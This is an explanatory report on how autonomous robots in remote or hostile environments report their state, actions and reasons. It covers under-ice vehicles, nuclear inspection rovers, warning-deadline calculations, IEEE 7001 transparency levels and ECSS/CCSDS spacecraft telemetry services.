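# Self-reporting and transparency standards for autonomous robots in remote or hostile environments

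## What does it mean for a robot to report on itself?

A robot reports on itself when it produces information about itself for people or other machines. The information may be as simple as a battery reading or as complex as an account of why the robot gave up one route and took another. Self-reports are mostly a convenience when someone can watch the robot. They matter far more when it works on Mars, under an ice shelf, inside a nuclear store or in a war zone, because people then depend largely on what it sends and records to learn what it is doing and, later, what it did.

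The University of Gothenburg's Ran, an autonomous underwater vehicle (a robot submarine), worked under these conditions. Over 27 days it travelled some 1,000 km back and forth beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica, mapping the underside of the ice with sonar. It went as far as 17 km into the cavity under the ice, according to SciTechDaily's *Revolutionary Submarine Mysteriously Disappears Without a Trace*. Anna Wåhlin, the oceanographer who led the research, told the National Oceanography Centre (2024) that it was daunting to see the vehicle disappear and work for over 24 hours without communication. During those hours nobody on the ship could know whether Ran was on course, had turned back or had stopped. It failed to return in January 2024.

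An underwater robot's silence has physical causes. Radio and Wi-Fi signals fade within a few centimetres in seawater, as *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) notes, so the robot must surface to reach a satellite. Ice stops it from surfacing to fix its position, send data and receive commands, which the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Communicating Under Sea Ice* calls the biggest obstacle to this kind of work. Sound travels under ice but carries very little data. In *Long Range Acoustic Communications and Navigation in the Arctic* (2016), Freitag, Ball and colleagues hung sound sources below buoys on the sea ice and got signals across more than 400 km, at about 1 bit per second. Each buoy sent 5 to 9 bytes every four hours to underwater gliders, which had a receiver but no sound source to reply with. An operator could have sent such a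 glider a new heading but would have received no reply until it reached open water.

### Autonomous robots, and remote or hostile places

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) defines autonomous robotic systems as those "controlled by software capable of making decisions without human intervention". *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the system make and carry out a decision to reach a goal without full, direct human control. This looser definition fits more working machines. Even Luckcuck and colleagues expect that people will, for the near future, keep directing these robots much as they direct other computerised tools.

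*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper written by engineers with staff of the UK's nuclear regulator, uses a robot vacuum cleaner to explain how autonomy goes beyond automation. An automatic cleaner follows the same path every time. An adaptive one may spend longer on the dirtiest area. An autonomous one may choose not to clean at all because someone in the house is asleep. Unless the machine reports its reason, an owner who comes home to a dirty floor can't tell whether it made a sensible choice or had a flat battery.

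Engineers also grade autonomy on numbered scales. The oldest, from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), has ten levels, and at the tenth the machine can operate without human supervision. Several other scales exist and none is generally accepted, so "level 7" means little without the name of the scale.

A place is remote when distance, delay or the lack of a link keeps people from seeing or steering the robot as it acts. It is hostile when something there harms people or machines, such as radiation, chemicals, high pressure, extreme weather or an enemy. Many places are both. Remoteness limits how much a robot can report and how soon, while hostility can cause problems even when the operator is nearby and the link is good. In a nuclear store, for example, radiation can upset the electronics that produce the report, and a breakdown can bring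 a person back into the danger that the robot was meant to remove. *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck and Farrell, 2020) records this second problem as a concern from workshops with the nuclear industry. The presence of an enemy is also a reason for a robot to keep silent, even when its link works.

### Five things to report

A robot can report its state, its actions, its reasons, its prospects and its identity.

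The most common kind of self-report describes the robot's state. The small underwater fleet in the 2025 paper sends compact 28-byte reports containing a vehicle's position, orientation, depth and a set of yes-or-no status flags. Engineers call this kind of routine information housekeeping data. It typically includes battery charge, temperature and operating mode.

An example from Luckcuck and colleagues shows the difference between reporting actions and reporting reasons. They imagine a wheeled rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste and takes a radiation reading at each waypoint on a list. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle, gives up on B and drives to C. The rover can report its action, which was driving to C, and its reasons, which were that its sensors indicated an obstacle and its rules forbid collisions. An operator who receives only a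 report of the action cannot tell whether the rover behaved well.

Prospects concern what the robot can still do, or will not do. A self-assessment is an estimate of how likely the robot is to complete a task within stated limits. The 2021 white paper describes two sources of information for such reports. Before the mission, engineers work out how long each part of the robot should last under the expected radiation, and onboard software can turn that into "health" information for the operator. Other software can compare the robot's behaviour with a formal description of the system and predict whether the robot is about to break a requirement.

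Identity starts to matter when several machines share a channel, or when a stranger meets one of them and wants to know whose it is. On a very low-bandwidth link, the sender may not need to spend bytes on identifying itself. In the underwater fleet, a lead vehicle asks the others for their status one at a time, so the order of the questions can show which vehicle is answering. Each of the Arctic buoys transmitted in its own four-minute slot, so the time of a transmission showed which buoy had sent it.

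A robot's self-reports are distinct from its findings about the world. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a ground robot that patrols a railway and warns a central server of possible landslips. The warning is a finding, while a report of the robot's battery level, or of its having skipped part of the track, is a self-report. The distinction is less clear when a robot explains its reasons, because the waste-store rover can justify its detour only by reporting what it took to be an obstacle.

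### Before, during and afterwards

A robot can make any of these reports before an action, during it, or afterwards from a record. In an example of the first kind, a nuclear inspector asks the waste-store rover why it cannot go to a certain waypoint. Before the rover moves, its software tests the instruction and replies that the waypoint is closer to a waste drum than the rules allow. The inspector learns about this limit without putting anything at risk. Luckcuck and colleagues had not built the system when they wrote, so the example shows what such a report would contain but does not prove that a robot can produce it reliably.

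During an action, a robot sends some reports on a schedule. One of these is the heartbeat, a short message sent at a fixed interval. A missing heartbeat signals a failure or a lost link (the robot and operator can no longer exchange messages). The robot also sends event reports when something happens, such as a fault, a change of mode, or a decision on board.

Some reports are available only after the mission. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a scenario in which a pair of underwater robots inspect the legs of a pier for up to four hours on one battery, and software generates the inspection reports only after people have retrieved the robot and transferred its data. The wait can be much longer. UNIAN's *Робот исчез в Антарктиде на 9 месяцев и вернулся с пугающими данными*, a Russian-language news report, relays an account from CSIRO, Australia's science agency, of a drifting float that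 was meant to surface every ten days and send its measurements by satellite. Currents carried it under an ice shelf, and the scientists believed for nine months that it was lost. It returned with 195 complete profiles of the water beneath the ice.

A late report can therefore be the most complete, but it is also the least certain to arrive, because the robot must first return or reach a place from which it can transmit. Freitag and colleagues deployed ten profiling floats in the Arctic in the same campaign as their buoys. None of the floats reported any data, and the team recovered none of them. The researchers could attribute the failure to report only to an unknown flaw in configuration or programming.

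### Who receives the report

The operator needs a small amount of information quickly. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that too much detail can delay an operator's decision at a critical moment, and that a shorter explanation may be better in an emergency. People nearby, such as workers in the same building, have no console and perhaps no training. They need to see what the robot is about to do and whether to keep clear of it. A robot under an ice shelf has no one nearby to inform.

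A regulator's interest starts earlier and reaches wider. Before the robot goes in, the regulator wants grounds for believing that it will keep to its limits in situations that nobody has yet seen, and a log of one uneventful day gives little help with that. An investigator comes after something has gone wrong and wants the order of events inside the machine, with times. (IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, divides recipients in much the same way and adds lawyers and expert witnesses, as *IEEE P7001*, a paper on its draft, sets out.)

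These needs conflict when the link has little bandwidth. The fleet's 28 bytes are enough for an operator to see that a vehicle is still running and where it is, but they contain almost nothing that would help an investigator work out why it turned left.

### Telemetry, records and explanations

Telemetry is the data a robot sends to a distant receiver, within the limits of the communication link. A record is the data it keeps for later investigation, usually in an on-board recorder that stores sensor, actuator and decision data. The record has to fit the on-board memory and survive. An explanation is an answer to why the robot did something, or cannot do it, in a form its recipient can use. It can fail even when the telemetry and record are faultless, because the recipient may not understand it.

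A record of what a robot did does not always explain why, though people easily confuse the two. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of driverless cars with simple event recorders, whose data showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. Speed, braking and steering angle do not show what the software identified the object ahead as. A record can support an explanation only if the system was designed to store the inputs to a decision along with its result. Luckcuck and colleagues propose a design that stores the sensor readings, the beliefs the software drew from them and the plan those beliefs triggered, and that composes an answer when a person asks.

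Transparency is broader than any of these. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes the IEEE standard's definition, which allows information to come from "an autonomous system or its designers". A designer's test report therefore counts towards transparency, though it is not a self-report.

### How closely people supervise

A breakdown published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides supervising automation into five tasks: planning the operation, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems and intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. The robot's reports determine how much of this a supervisor can still do.

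Under continuous supervision, a person follows the robot throughout and can step in at any time. In the underwater fleet, for example, an operator watches the status of every vehicle on a screen and can send a sound signal that aborts the mission. The status updates are not strictly continuous, because the channel carries one packet of at most 30 bytes every 4 seconds and the vehicles take turns. With five vehicles, each could update its status once every 20 seconds at best.

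Under supervision by exception, the person remains responsible but acts only when something calls for it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described such jobs as combining very high responsibility with very little to do. A related fear, raised at the nuclear workshops that Luckcuck and Farrell describe, is that people around a robot grow complacent. This arrangement also relies on the robot to recognise that something is wrong before anybody else can. If it misses a fault, it sends no event report, and the operator's screen looks the same as when everything is working. A heartbeat can reveal that the robot or its link is dead, but not that a working robot has failed to recognise a problem.

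When people can only review the mission afterwards, as with Ran, they can still plan, program and learn, but they can't monitor or intervene. The robot then has to handle problems alone, usually by entering a fallback state, a condition defined in advance for when it can no longer stay within the capabilities and limits set for it. The pier robots' fallback is simply to return to the surface if the battery runs low or a fault occurs.

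The 2021 white paper recommends that designers pair any component that is hard to analyse with a simpler monitor, which can write to a log, alert a person or take corrective action. The right choice depends on how closely people supervise the robot, because an alert is useless if nobody can receive it and a log alone offers no protection during the mission. In 2024, Abeywickrama and colleagues brought together six British regulatory and assurance bodies to discuss inspection robots and found that the appropriate level of human supervision was a recurring concern across several sectors.

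### Where the duty to report comes from

A robot owner's obligation to make the robot report can come from four sources, all outside the technology itself. These sources differ in who can enforce the obligation.

The law is binding, and regulators can enforce it by refusing permission or imposing penalties, but it may not specify what a report must contain. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation checks the safety of any system on a nuclear site, yet Luckcuck and Farrell found in 2020 that its guides were more descriptive than prescriptive and that it had issued none specific to autonomous systems. An operator could therefore be required to show that a robot was safe without being told which messages the robot must send. The 2021 white paper filled part of this gap with recommendations for developers, which are not legally binding.

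A voluntary standard such as IEEE 7001 binds nobody until an organisation adopts it, or until a law or a contract makes it compulsory.

Contracts and mission rules bind only those who take part in a project. A customer, a launch provider or a space agency can require particular reports as a condition of taking part, often through the concept of operations, the document that describes what the robot will do, where, under whose supervision and over which communication links. At a 2019 workshop on space security, Luckcuck and Farrell heard that other organisations could and often did disregard the rules that the European Space Agency enforces at launch, and that satellites that failed to meet them might still fly. This was the view of 29 people from industry and universities about cyber security, so it is weak evidence about reporting rules.

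Operators themselves decide much of what their robots report from day to day. Kukulya et al. (2010) describe an underwater vehicle that automatically sends its status and environmental readings at regular intervals. It also answers queries from a base station, which can be scheduled or sent whenever the operator wants. Where no outside rule sets the reporting interval, the operator can lengthen it to save power without telling anyone else.

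## How is it decided what a robot must report?

When an operator is free to choose what a robot reports and how often, engineers can base the choice on the robot's mission. They do this in five steps: describe how people will use the robot, work out what could go wrong, list what each person must know to act, set a deadline for each report, and test whether the robot meets it. These steps come from ordinary safety engineering, and a builder can follow them whether or not any law requires it.

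### From the mission to its hazards

Deriving the reporting requirements starts with the concept of operations, a document that the international code for uncrewed ships also relies on. Abeywickrama and colleagues give a short example in which a ground robot regularly inspects a room containing radioactive material and takes high-quality images for analysis. They assume that the robot receives a detailed map of the inspection points, that its charging station is outside the room, and that radiation levels stay stable after the robot enters.

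Any of these assumptions may turn out to be wrong, and each gives the robot something it may need to report. If somebody has moved a drum since the surveyors made the map, the robot may have to report that it cannot reach an inspection point. Because the charger is outside the room, the robot can strand itself by staying too long, so the operator needs to know how much charge it has left. A rise in radiation could damage the electronics, so the operator needs to know about it before deciding whether to continue the visit.

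A concept of operations can also describe the mission stage by stage. *Symbiotic System of Systems Design for Safe and Resilient Autonomous Robotics* (2021) divides a confined-space inspection for offshore wind farms into eight stages. People first map the area by driving the robot remotely. The robot then waits at a base point for orders over a wireless link, and must certify at this stage that it is fully deployable. The operator needs this self-report to decide whether to begin.

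*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fuller method. SACE, from the University of York, helps developers build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It has no legal force. The developer begins by defining the operating context, which covers the tasks the robot performs autonomously, the conditions in which it may perform them, and the scenarios it may encounter there. The developer needs to describe the conditions in enough detail to reveal dangers. For example, a description of an office that lists only "doors" would miss that a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect a translucent one.

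The developer then describes each hazardous scenario as a combination of what the robot is doing, the state of its surroundings and a decision it makes. In one scenario, for example, the inspection robot might be working at the far end of the room, where a blocked aisle has lengthened its route back, when it decides to continue to the next inspection point.

SACE divides the safety argument into a claim about operation inside the defined context and another about operation outside it. For the second claim, developers have to show that the robot can recognise the boundary, cross it safely and follow a minimum-risk strategy beyond it. Crossing the boundary is a natural trigger for an event report, because the argument for normal operation no longer applies. However, Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in a complex, open environment. A set of reports based on known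 scenarios will therefore also have gaps.

### How missing feedback leads to harm

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is especially useful for identifying what a robot must report. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then diagrams who or what controls what. Commands run down the diagram from the operator to the robot, and feedback runs back up.

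The analyst next asks how each command could lead to harm. The operator might fail to give the command, or give it when it is dangerous. It might come too early, too late or in the wrong order. A command that acts over a period, such as "keep driving", might also stop too soon or go on too long.

Finally, the analyst asks why any of this would happen, and poor feedback is a large part of the answer. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a model of what it controls, and feedback keeps that model up to date. When feedback is missing, late or wrong, an operator can make a dangerous decision that is sensible given what the screen shows.

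For example, if the operator does not recall the inspection robot to its charger while it still has enough charge for the journey, a person may have to go in and fetch it, and could be harmed. Each reason the operator might not give the command in time leads to a different reporting requirement.

| Why the recall might fail | What the robot should report |
|---|---|
| The battery reading never arrives | A reading at a fixed interval, so that the operator can see a gap |
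| An old reading looks current | The time of measurement with every reading |
| The reading is wrong | A second indication, such as the current drawn since the last charge |
| The operator cannot judge whether the charge is enough | Minutes of charge left, next to minutes needed to return |
| The recall does not reach the robot | An acknowledgement, then a report that the robot has turned back |

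The same exercise has to cover everyone who might act. A worker outside the door needs to know that the robot is about to come out, and the maintenance team needs to know that its battery is losing capacity. An analyst using STPA will identify a report only if its recipient is in the diagram, and accident investigators are easy to leave out because they control nothing during the mission. Researchers have also asked nuclear workers what they want a robot to explain, which can reveal needs that an analyst would not think of.

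### Setting a deadline

A warning helps only if enough time remains to act on it. The operator has to decide what to do, the command has to reach the robot, and the robot has to recover, all before the harm occurs. This gives a simple formula:

*latest useful arrival = time of harm − (decision time + command delivery time + recovery time)*

The robot must send the warning even earlier to allow for transmission time and any wait for the channel. Engineers should use the earliest plausible time of harm and the slow end of every other estimate, because a warning timed using averages would often come too late.

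For example, suppose the inspection robot's battery will run flat at 10:40 (all figures here are invented). The drive from the farthest inspection point to the charger takes 12 minutes. The operator has other work and may need 8 minutes to notice the warning and decide, and the command could take 1 minute to reach the robot if the first attempts fail. The total is 21 minutes, so the warning must arrive by 10:19.

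If the robot sends its battery status every five minutes, a low reading may go unreported for up to five minutes. The robot must therefore reach its warning threshold by 10:14, with 26 minutes of charge left. To tolerate one lost message, the threshold has to rise to 31 minutes. If the robot instead sent an event report at once and repeated it every few seconds until the operator's console acknowledged it, the threshold could fall to little more than 21 minutes, allowing almost ten more minutes of inspection on every visit.

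The same robot may face a hazard too sudden for any operator to respond to in time. If it is moving at half a metre per second and detects a drum two metres ahead, it has four seconds before it hits the drum. It has to stop by itself, however good the link is, and report to the operator afterwards.

Under an ice shelf, an operator may be unable to respond in time even to a slow hazard. Suppose a vehicle has six hours of charge left and is 17 km inside the cavity, the farthest that Ran went. At an assumed 1.5 metres per second, it needs just over three hours to get out. If it has no link for 24 hours, as Ran's team experienced, a command takes that long to reach it. Adding ten minutes for a decision and the journey out gives more than 27 hours. The operator would therefore have needed the report about 21 hours ago to get the vehicle out before its charge ran out.

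Before the vehicle dives, the team has to give it the authority to turn back and a rule for when to do so, because better wording or a more alert operator cannot help here. The team can still learn from the report later how much charge was left, which rule applied and why the battery drained so fast. The report now has to arrive before the team's next decision, which is probably whether to launch again and on what route.

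A negative result like this can also expose a mistake in the concept of operations. Under SACE, developers should define the division of responsibility wherever a person must monitor the system and intervene. If the arithmetic shows the person could never intervene in time, the developers have to change the mission, improve the link or move the decision on board.

Moving the decision on board makes the safety case harder to write. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) presents a first attempt at one for an autonomous robot on a British nuclear site, and concludes that existing hazard analysis methods still apply. It also finds a gap where the autonomy is part of the protection, and offers only a potential way to close it. This gap affects any vehicle that must decide for itself when to turn back.

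### Testing the requirement

The deadline can now be written as a testable requirement: a low-battery warning shall reach the operator's screen from any inspection point at least 21 minutes before the battery runs flat. Engineers could place the robot at the far end of a mock-up room, run the battery down to the threshold and time the warning. They should also time the response of an operator, preferably one busy with another task, and check that the robot gets back to the charger. In further runs they could block a status message, freeze the battery reading or cut the link.

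The number of test runs limits how confident engineers can be in the robot. If it passes all 50 independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 6% of the time, and only under the conditions they tested. For the under-ice vehicle, they would test whether it turns back at the right moment and whether the team can read its account of the decision afterwards.

### What IEEE 7001 adds

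The deadline formula is for people who can still change the outcome. Regulators, investigators and the public also have a claim to information, and IEEE 7001-2021 is an attempt to write requirements that serve all these groups. IEEE (2022) lists it as an active standard, approved in December 2021, published in March 2022 and free to read. It applies to software such as chatbots as well as to robots.

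Under the standard, information counts as transparency only if it is honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and presented in a form that is meaningful to its recipient. The standard defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The table below paraphrases the levels for two of these groups, based on the shortened definitions for robots in *IEEE P7001* and, for user level 5, on *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024). Schor and colleagues used the August 2021 draft and saw no significant differences from the published text that affected their study.

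| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | None |
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device records the situation around the robot for playback |
| 2 | The user can learn from an interactive simulation or training material | A log records sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, with dates and times |
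| 3 | The robot explains on request what it has just done | The log follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The robot answers "what would you do if …?" | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | The robot explains its behaviour continuously and adapts to the user's needs | The designers also supply tools for visualising the log |

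The investigator levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. A designer may offer users a simulation in place of a manual, because the user levels are not cumulative.

The requirements for the other groups apply to the designer as much as to the robot. For the public, level 1 requires a robot to identify itself as an autonomous system, and level 2 adds information about its sensors and the data it stores. Certifiers need documents that show how the designers checked the system and, at level 3, a high-level simulation of it. For lawyers, the lowest level requires certified quality management, and successive levels require an ethical risk assessment, a process of ethical governance, and finally complete audit trails.

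Before or during design, an organisation can write a System Transparency Specification, which sets out the level each group requires and why. Once a system exists, an assessor can carry out a System Transparency Assessment, which records the levels the system achieves and the evidence for them. *IEEE P7001* illustrates the specification with an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner, which needs level 3 for investigators but not level 4 or 5, because it has few behaviours and does not learn. The paper's example of an assessment is an imaginary robot teddy bear, which reaches level 2 for investigators, assuming its makers have added the data recorder that an earlier risk assessment recommended.

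### A specification for an under-ice vehicle

A specification for a survey vehicle like Ran might look like this. The levels are examples; in practice, an ethical risk assessment should guide the choice.

| Group | Required level | What the builder must provide | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (the survey team) | 1, 2 and 4 | A manual, a simulation of the planned dive, and answers before launch to questions such as "what would you do if your sonar failed?" | The team can ask nothing during the dive |
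| General public | 1 | Hull markings that identify an autonomous vehicle | Nobody will meet it under the ice, but a passing ship may find it adrift |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | Test documents and a high-level simulation | Nobody can watch it at work |
| Accident investigators | 4 | A time-stamped log, in a standard format, of inputs, commands, outputs, decisions and reasons | There will be no witnesses |
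| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | Certified quality management and an ethical risk assessment | It works far from people and collects no personal data |

The user levels are not in order of usefulness under the ice. Level 4 is more useful than level 3 because the team can question the vehicle only before it leaves, and a level 3 explanation of what it has "just" done will be hours old when anyone reads it. Level 5 needs a continuous link, so it is impossible during the dive.

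The finished vehicle would reach only level 2 for investigators if it logged every decision with its reasons but used the builder's own format, because the levels are cumulative and level 3 requires an existing standard format. Robots in general had no such format when the drafters described the levels in 2021. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) proposed an open one, but for robots that interact socially with people rather than for underwater vehicles.

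### Where the standard falls short

IEEE 7001 is voluntary and easy to comply with. A system only has to reach level 1 for a single group, so a builder could comply by supplying a user manual. The drafters therefore call it misleading to state only that a system complies, and want the full set of levels reported instead.

The standard also does not suit slow links. The draft that Schor and colleagues used specifies a "brief and immediate" explanation at user levels 3 and 4, but none of the level definitions above sets a limit in bytes or seconds. On the Arctic link that carried about 1 bit per second, a 100-character explanation would take more than 13 minutes to send at eight bits per character. A designer could instead send a one-byte code, which takes eight seconds and can select any of 256 explanations stored on the ship. The standard allows such methods but does not require them. IEEE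 also excludes transparency between systems from the standard's scope, although a remote robot may depend on a buoy or another robot to relay its reports.

Even if Ran had met level 5 for investigators, they would have had no log to open after it disappeared unless it had already sent out a copy. Someone specifying a remote robot therefore has to add requirements for deadlines, message sizes and the survival of the record, and can derive these from the hazards.

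Each level describes a property that an assessor can find to be present or absent. *IEEE P7001* explains that the levels are qualitative because transparency, unlike energy consumption, is not a single physical property that can be measured. The working group settled on five levels as a compromise between fine detail and levels that people could tell apart. Level 1 reflects what a well-designed system of the time would offer, while some higher levels deliberately require techniques that researchers were still developing. The wording had to suit every kind of autonomous system, and the drafters hoped that more precise standards for particular fields would follow. IEEE's page for the working group lists no active projects.

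The drafters also saw dangers in too much explanation. A system that interprets its own log may introduce errors or bias, and an explanation can make people overconfident in the system. Disclosure can also conflict with security and privacy.

An assessor may not be able to settle each level with a yes or no. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build such systems and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee judged one of levels 1 to 3 for users, applied to a scenario from the standard. Four found the level appropriate, eleven found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate. One engineer could not say whether a product would meet level 1, because the wording did not specify who the users were or what they needed to know. The order of the levels is also in doubt, because half of the survey respondents who rated level 2 thought it difficult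 to provide, compared with just over a third for level 3. But most participants were software designers, and the scenarios concerned credit scoring and video moderation, so a team that builds underwater vehicles might judge the levels differently.

Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, in *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, compared seven standards, guidelines and laws, including the EU's AI Act but not IEEE 7001. They found that the documents differ widely in what information they require and for whom, and that their definitions are often vague. ISO/IEC has since published ISO/IEC 12792 (2025), a taxonomy that organises transparency information at several levels, including a system's context, and explains how that information relates to different stakeholders' objectives. It could give people writing requirements a common vocabulary.

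There is little published evidence that anyone has used IEEE 7001 on working robots. OECD's *IEEE 7001-2021*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists no use cases, although the catalogue depends on users to submit them. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* documents one use, in an experiment where researchers based the transparency condition on the standard's requirements for users and bystanders. In that condition, a humanlike service robot gave more and better information, supported by gestures, and the researchers put up signs around it. Participants were face to face with the robot, so the experiment offers little guidance for a vehicle whose explanations arrive a day later or through a channel that carries a few bytes at a time.

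## How do spacecraft and underwater vehicles report over slow or delayed links?

A spacecraft's radio signal from Mars takes minutes to arrive, but it can carry a lot of data once a ground station is receiving it. An underwater vehicle's sound signal crosses a few kilometres of sea in seconds but carries very little data. Engineers therefore work out how long a report would take to arrive before deciding what it should contain.

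### How long a report takes

The delivery time of a report is the sum of three terms:

*delivery time = wait for contact + travel time + (size ÷ data rate)*

The delay in receiving a report has three parts. The first is the wait until the robot and the receiver can next exchange messages, for example when a vehicle surfaces or an antenna on Earth becomes free. The second is the signal's travel time, which is the distance divided by the signal's speed. The third is the time the transmitter needs to send every bit.

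The table below compares sending a 64-bit status message with sending a one-megabyte image. It assumes an underwater vehicle 3 km from its ship with an 80-bit-per-second acoustic modem, and a robot on Mars with a direct 500-bit-per-second link to Earth and a six-hour wait for an antenna. The one-way signal time from Mars varies between about 3 and 22 minutes, and the table uses 12.

| Report | Wait | Travel | Size ÷ rate | Total |
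|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, underwater | None | 2 seconds | 0.8 seconds | About 3 seconds |
| Image, underwater | None | 2 seconds | 27.8 hours | About 28 hours |
| Status, Mars | 6 hours | 12 minutes | 0.1 seconds | 6 hours 12 minutes |
| Image, Mars | 6 hours | 12 minutes | 4.4 hours | 10 hours 39 minutes |

Underwater, almost all of the image's delivery time comes from its size, so a smaller image would arrive much sooner. On the Arctic link that carried about 1 bit per second, the same image would take three months. On Mars, shortening the status message would save no noticeable time, while an earlier antenna booking could save hours.

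The formula covers one leg and assumes that no data is lost. When a rover reports through an orbiter, the total time is the sum of both legs, including the time the report is stored on the orbiter. If part of a report is lost and has to be requested again from Earth, the request and the reply add at least 24 minutes at the distance assumed here.

### How old the operator's information is

When a report arrives, its information is already as old as the delivery time, and it keeps aging until the next report arrives. If the underwater vehicle measures its battery and reports the result every ten minutes, with a delivery time of 3 seconds, the operator's figure is between 3 seconds and just over ten minutes old. One lost message raises the maximum to just over twenty minutes.

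When a robot on Mars stops, an operator on Earth learns of it at least 12 minutes later, and a command sent in response can't reach the robot until at least 24 minutes after it stopped. These delays use up the time available before the reporting deadline.

A message may also spend hours in a queue, so its arrival time is a poor substitute for the time of measurement.

### What European spacecraft report

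The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a collaboration between the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry, publishes two standards that cover spacecraft reporting. *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (ECSS-E-ST-70-41C, 2016) defines the messages that a spacecraft and its controllers exchange. *Space segment operability* (ECSS-E-ST-70-11C Rev.1, 2025) sets out what controllers must be able to see and do. Both are voluntary, and each mission selects the requirements it needs. BSI's *Space engineering telemetry and telecommand packet utilization*, the catalogue entry for the British edition of the packet standard, confirms that no mission has to apply all of it.

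The packet standard sorts messages into numbered services, listed in *ECSS-E-ST-70-41C Status* (Valera, 2015). Four of these services handle most self-reporting.

Service 1 confirms commands through separate reports that the spacecraft has accepted a command, started it and completed it, or that it failed at one of those stages. An operator who sees only that the spacecraft accepted "open the valve" knows that a valid message arrived, but not whether the valve is open. The operability standard requires confirmation of acceptance for every command except those that hardware carries out without software, and it requires the spacecraft to report every failure. Controllers must be able to switch off success reports. This reduces traffic on a slow link, but they then have to check the housekeeping data for each command's effect.

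Service 3 sends housekeeping data at regular intervals. ECSS requires each value to be complete in itself, which rules out messages such as "battery down 2% since the last report". If one such message went missing, every later battery figure would be wrong. The packet must also contain the information needed to judge whether a value is valid. A gyroscope with no power, for example, may still give a random reading.

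Service 5 sends event reports, which are either informative or describe an anomaly of low, medium or high severity. Under the operability standard, an anomaly report must identify the anomaly, give the time it occurred and include the data that led the software to detect it. The software must not resend the same report every time it checks and finds the same fault, because the repeats could fill the link. Engineers choose each event's severity in advance, so a fault that is worse than they expected may be reported with too low a severity.

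Service 12 monitors values on board, checking whether they have crossed a limit, differ from an expected value or have changed too much between readings. A failed check can trigger an event report and, through another service, an automatic response. The operability standard does not allow a single bad reading to trigger fault handling, since the reading itself may be faulty. This reduces false alarms but delays real ones. If the software reads a temperature every ten seconds and needs three bad readings in a row, it raises the alarm at least 20 seconds after the first bad reading.

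### What the CCSDS standards add

The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which the world's space agencies agree on common communication formats, supplies the underlying layers. Its space packet is a standard format that identifies the on-board process that sent the data and numbers each packet, so that ground operators can tell when one is missing. Sandia National Laboratories' *ECSS Packet Utilization Standard* explains how the European messages fit inside the packet. The messages use the part that CCSDS leaves for users to define, and add a second header containing the type of service.

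Other CCSDS standards deal with lost data. One protocol, COP-1, checks that commands arrive in order and has the ground resend any that are missing. Another, CFDP, transfers whole files and can resend only the missing pieces. These standards help a report arrive complete, but the mission decides what to include in it.

The European packet standard is under revision. ECSS's *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2024) is a draft open for public comment until 28 February 2025. It changes how spacecraft confirm commands and report housekeeping data, and adds services for transferring files and managing a log of critical packets. In October 2025, Bourdoux, Mevi and Peña Hidalgo (2025) still described the update as upcoming in *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization*, a talk at a European Space Agency event. The operability standard, whose 2008 edition was also replaced in October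 2025, cites the packet standard without a date, so the reference will apply to the new edition once ECSS publishes one.

### More autonomy means more to report

ECSS defines four levels of autonomy for routine operations. Its table of levels includes no reporting duties, but what controllers already know differs at each level. The last column below is an inference from that difference.

| Level | How the spacecraft operates | What controllers need to learn |
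|---|---|---|
| E1 | Controllers direct it in real time, with some stored commands for safety | Whether each command worked |
| E2 | It follows a schedule that controllers prepared | Which scheduled commands ran, when, and which failed |
| E3 | It responds to events, using stored procedures | Which event occurred and which procedure it started |
| E4 | It changes its own plan to reach a goal | The new plan, and what made the old one unsuitable |

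Some duties apply at every level. The spacecraft must report every autonomous action of operational significance, which means any action that changes its configuration or requires people to step in. Controllers must also be able to obtain the values that any autonomous function used and produced. An engineer could use them, for example, to work out why the spacecraft closed a valve when a pressure crossed a limit.

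Working out why a planner dropped one target for another would be much harder, because the inputs and the final plan do not show which alternatives it rejected. The operability standard refers to detailed requirements for schedules, stored procedures and responses to events, but to none for replanning towards a goal. It also omits the special requirements for communicating through other spacecraft, although a robot on another planet may depend on an orbiter to relay its reports.

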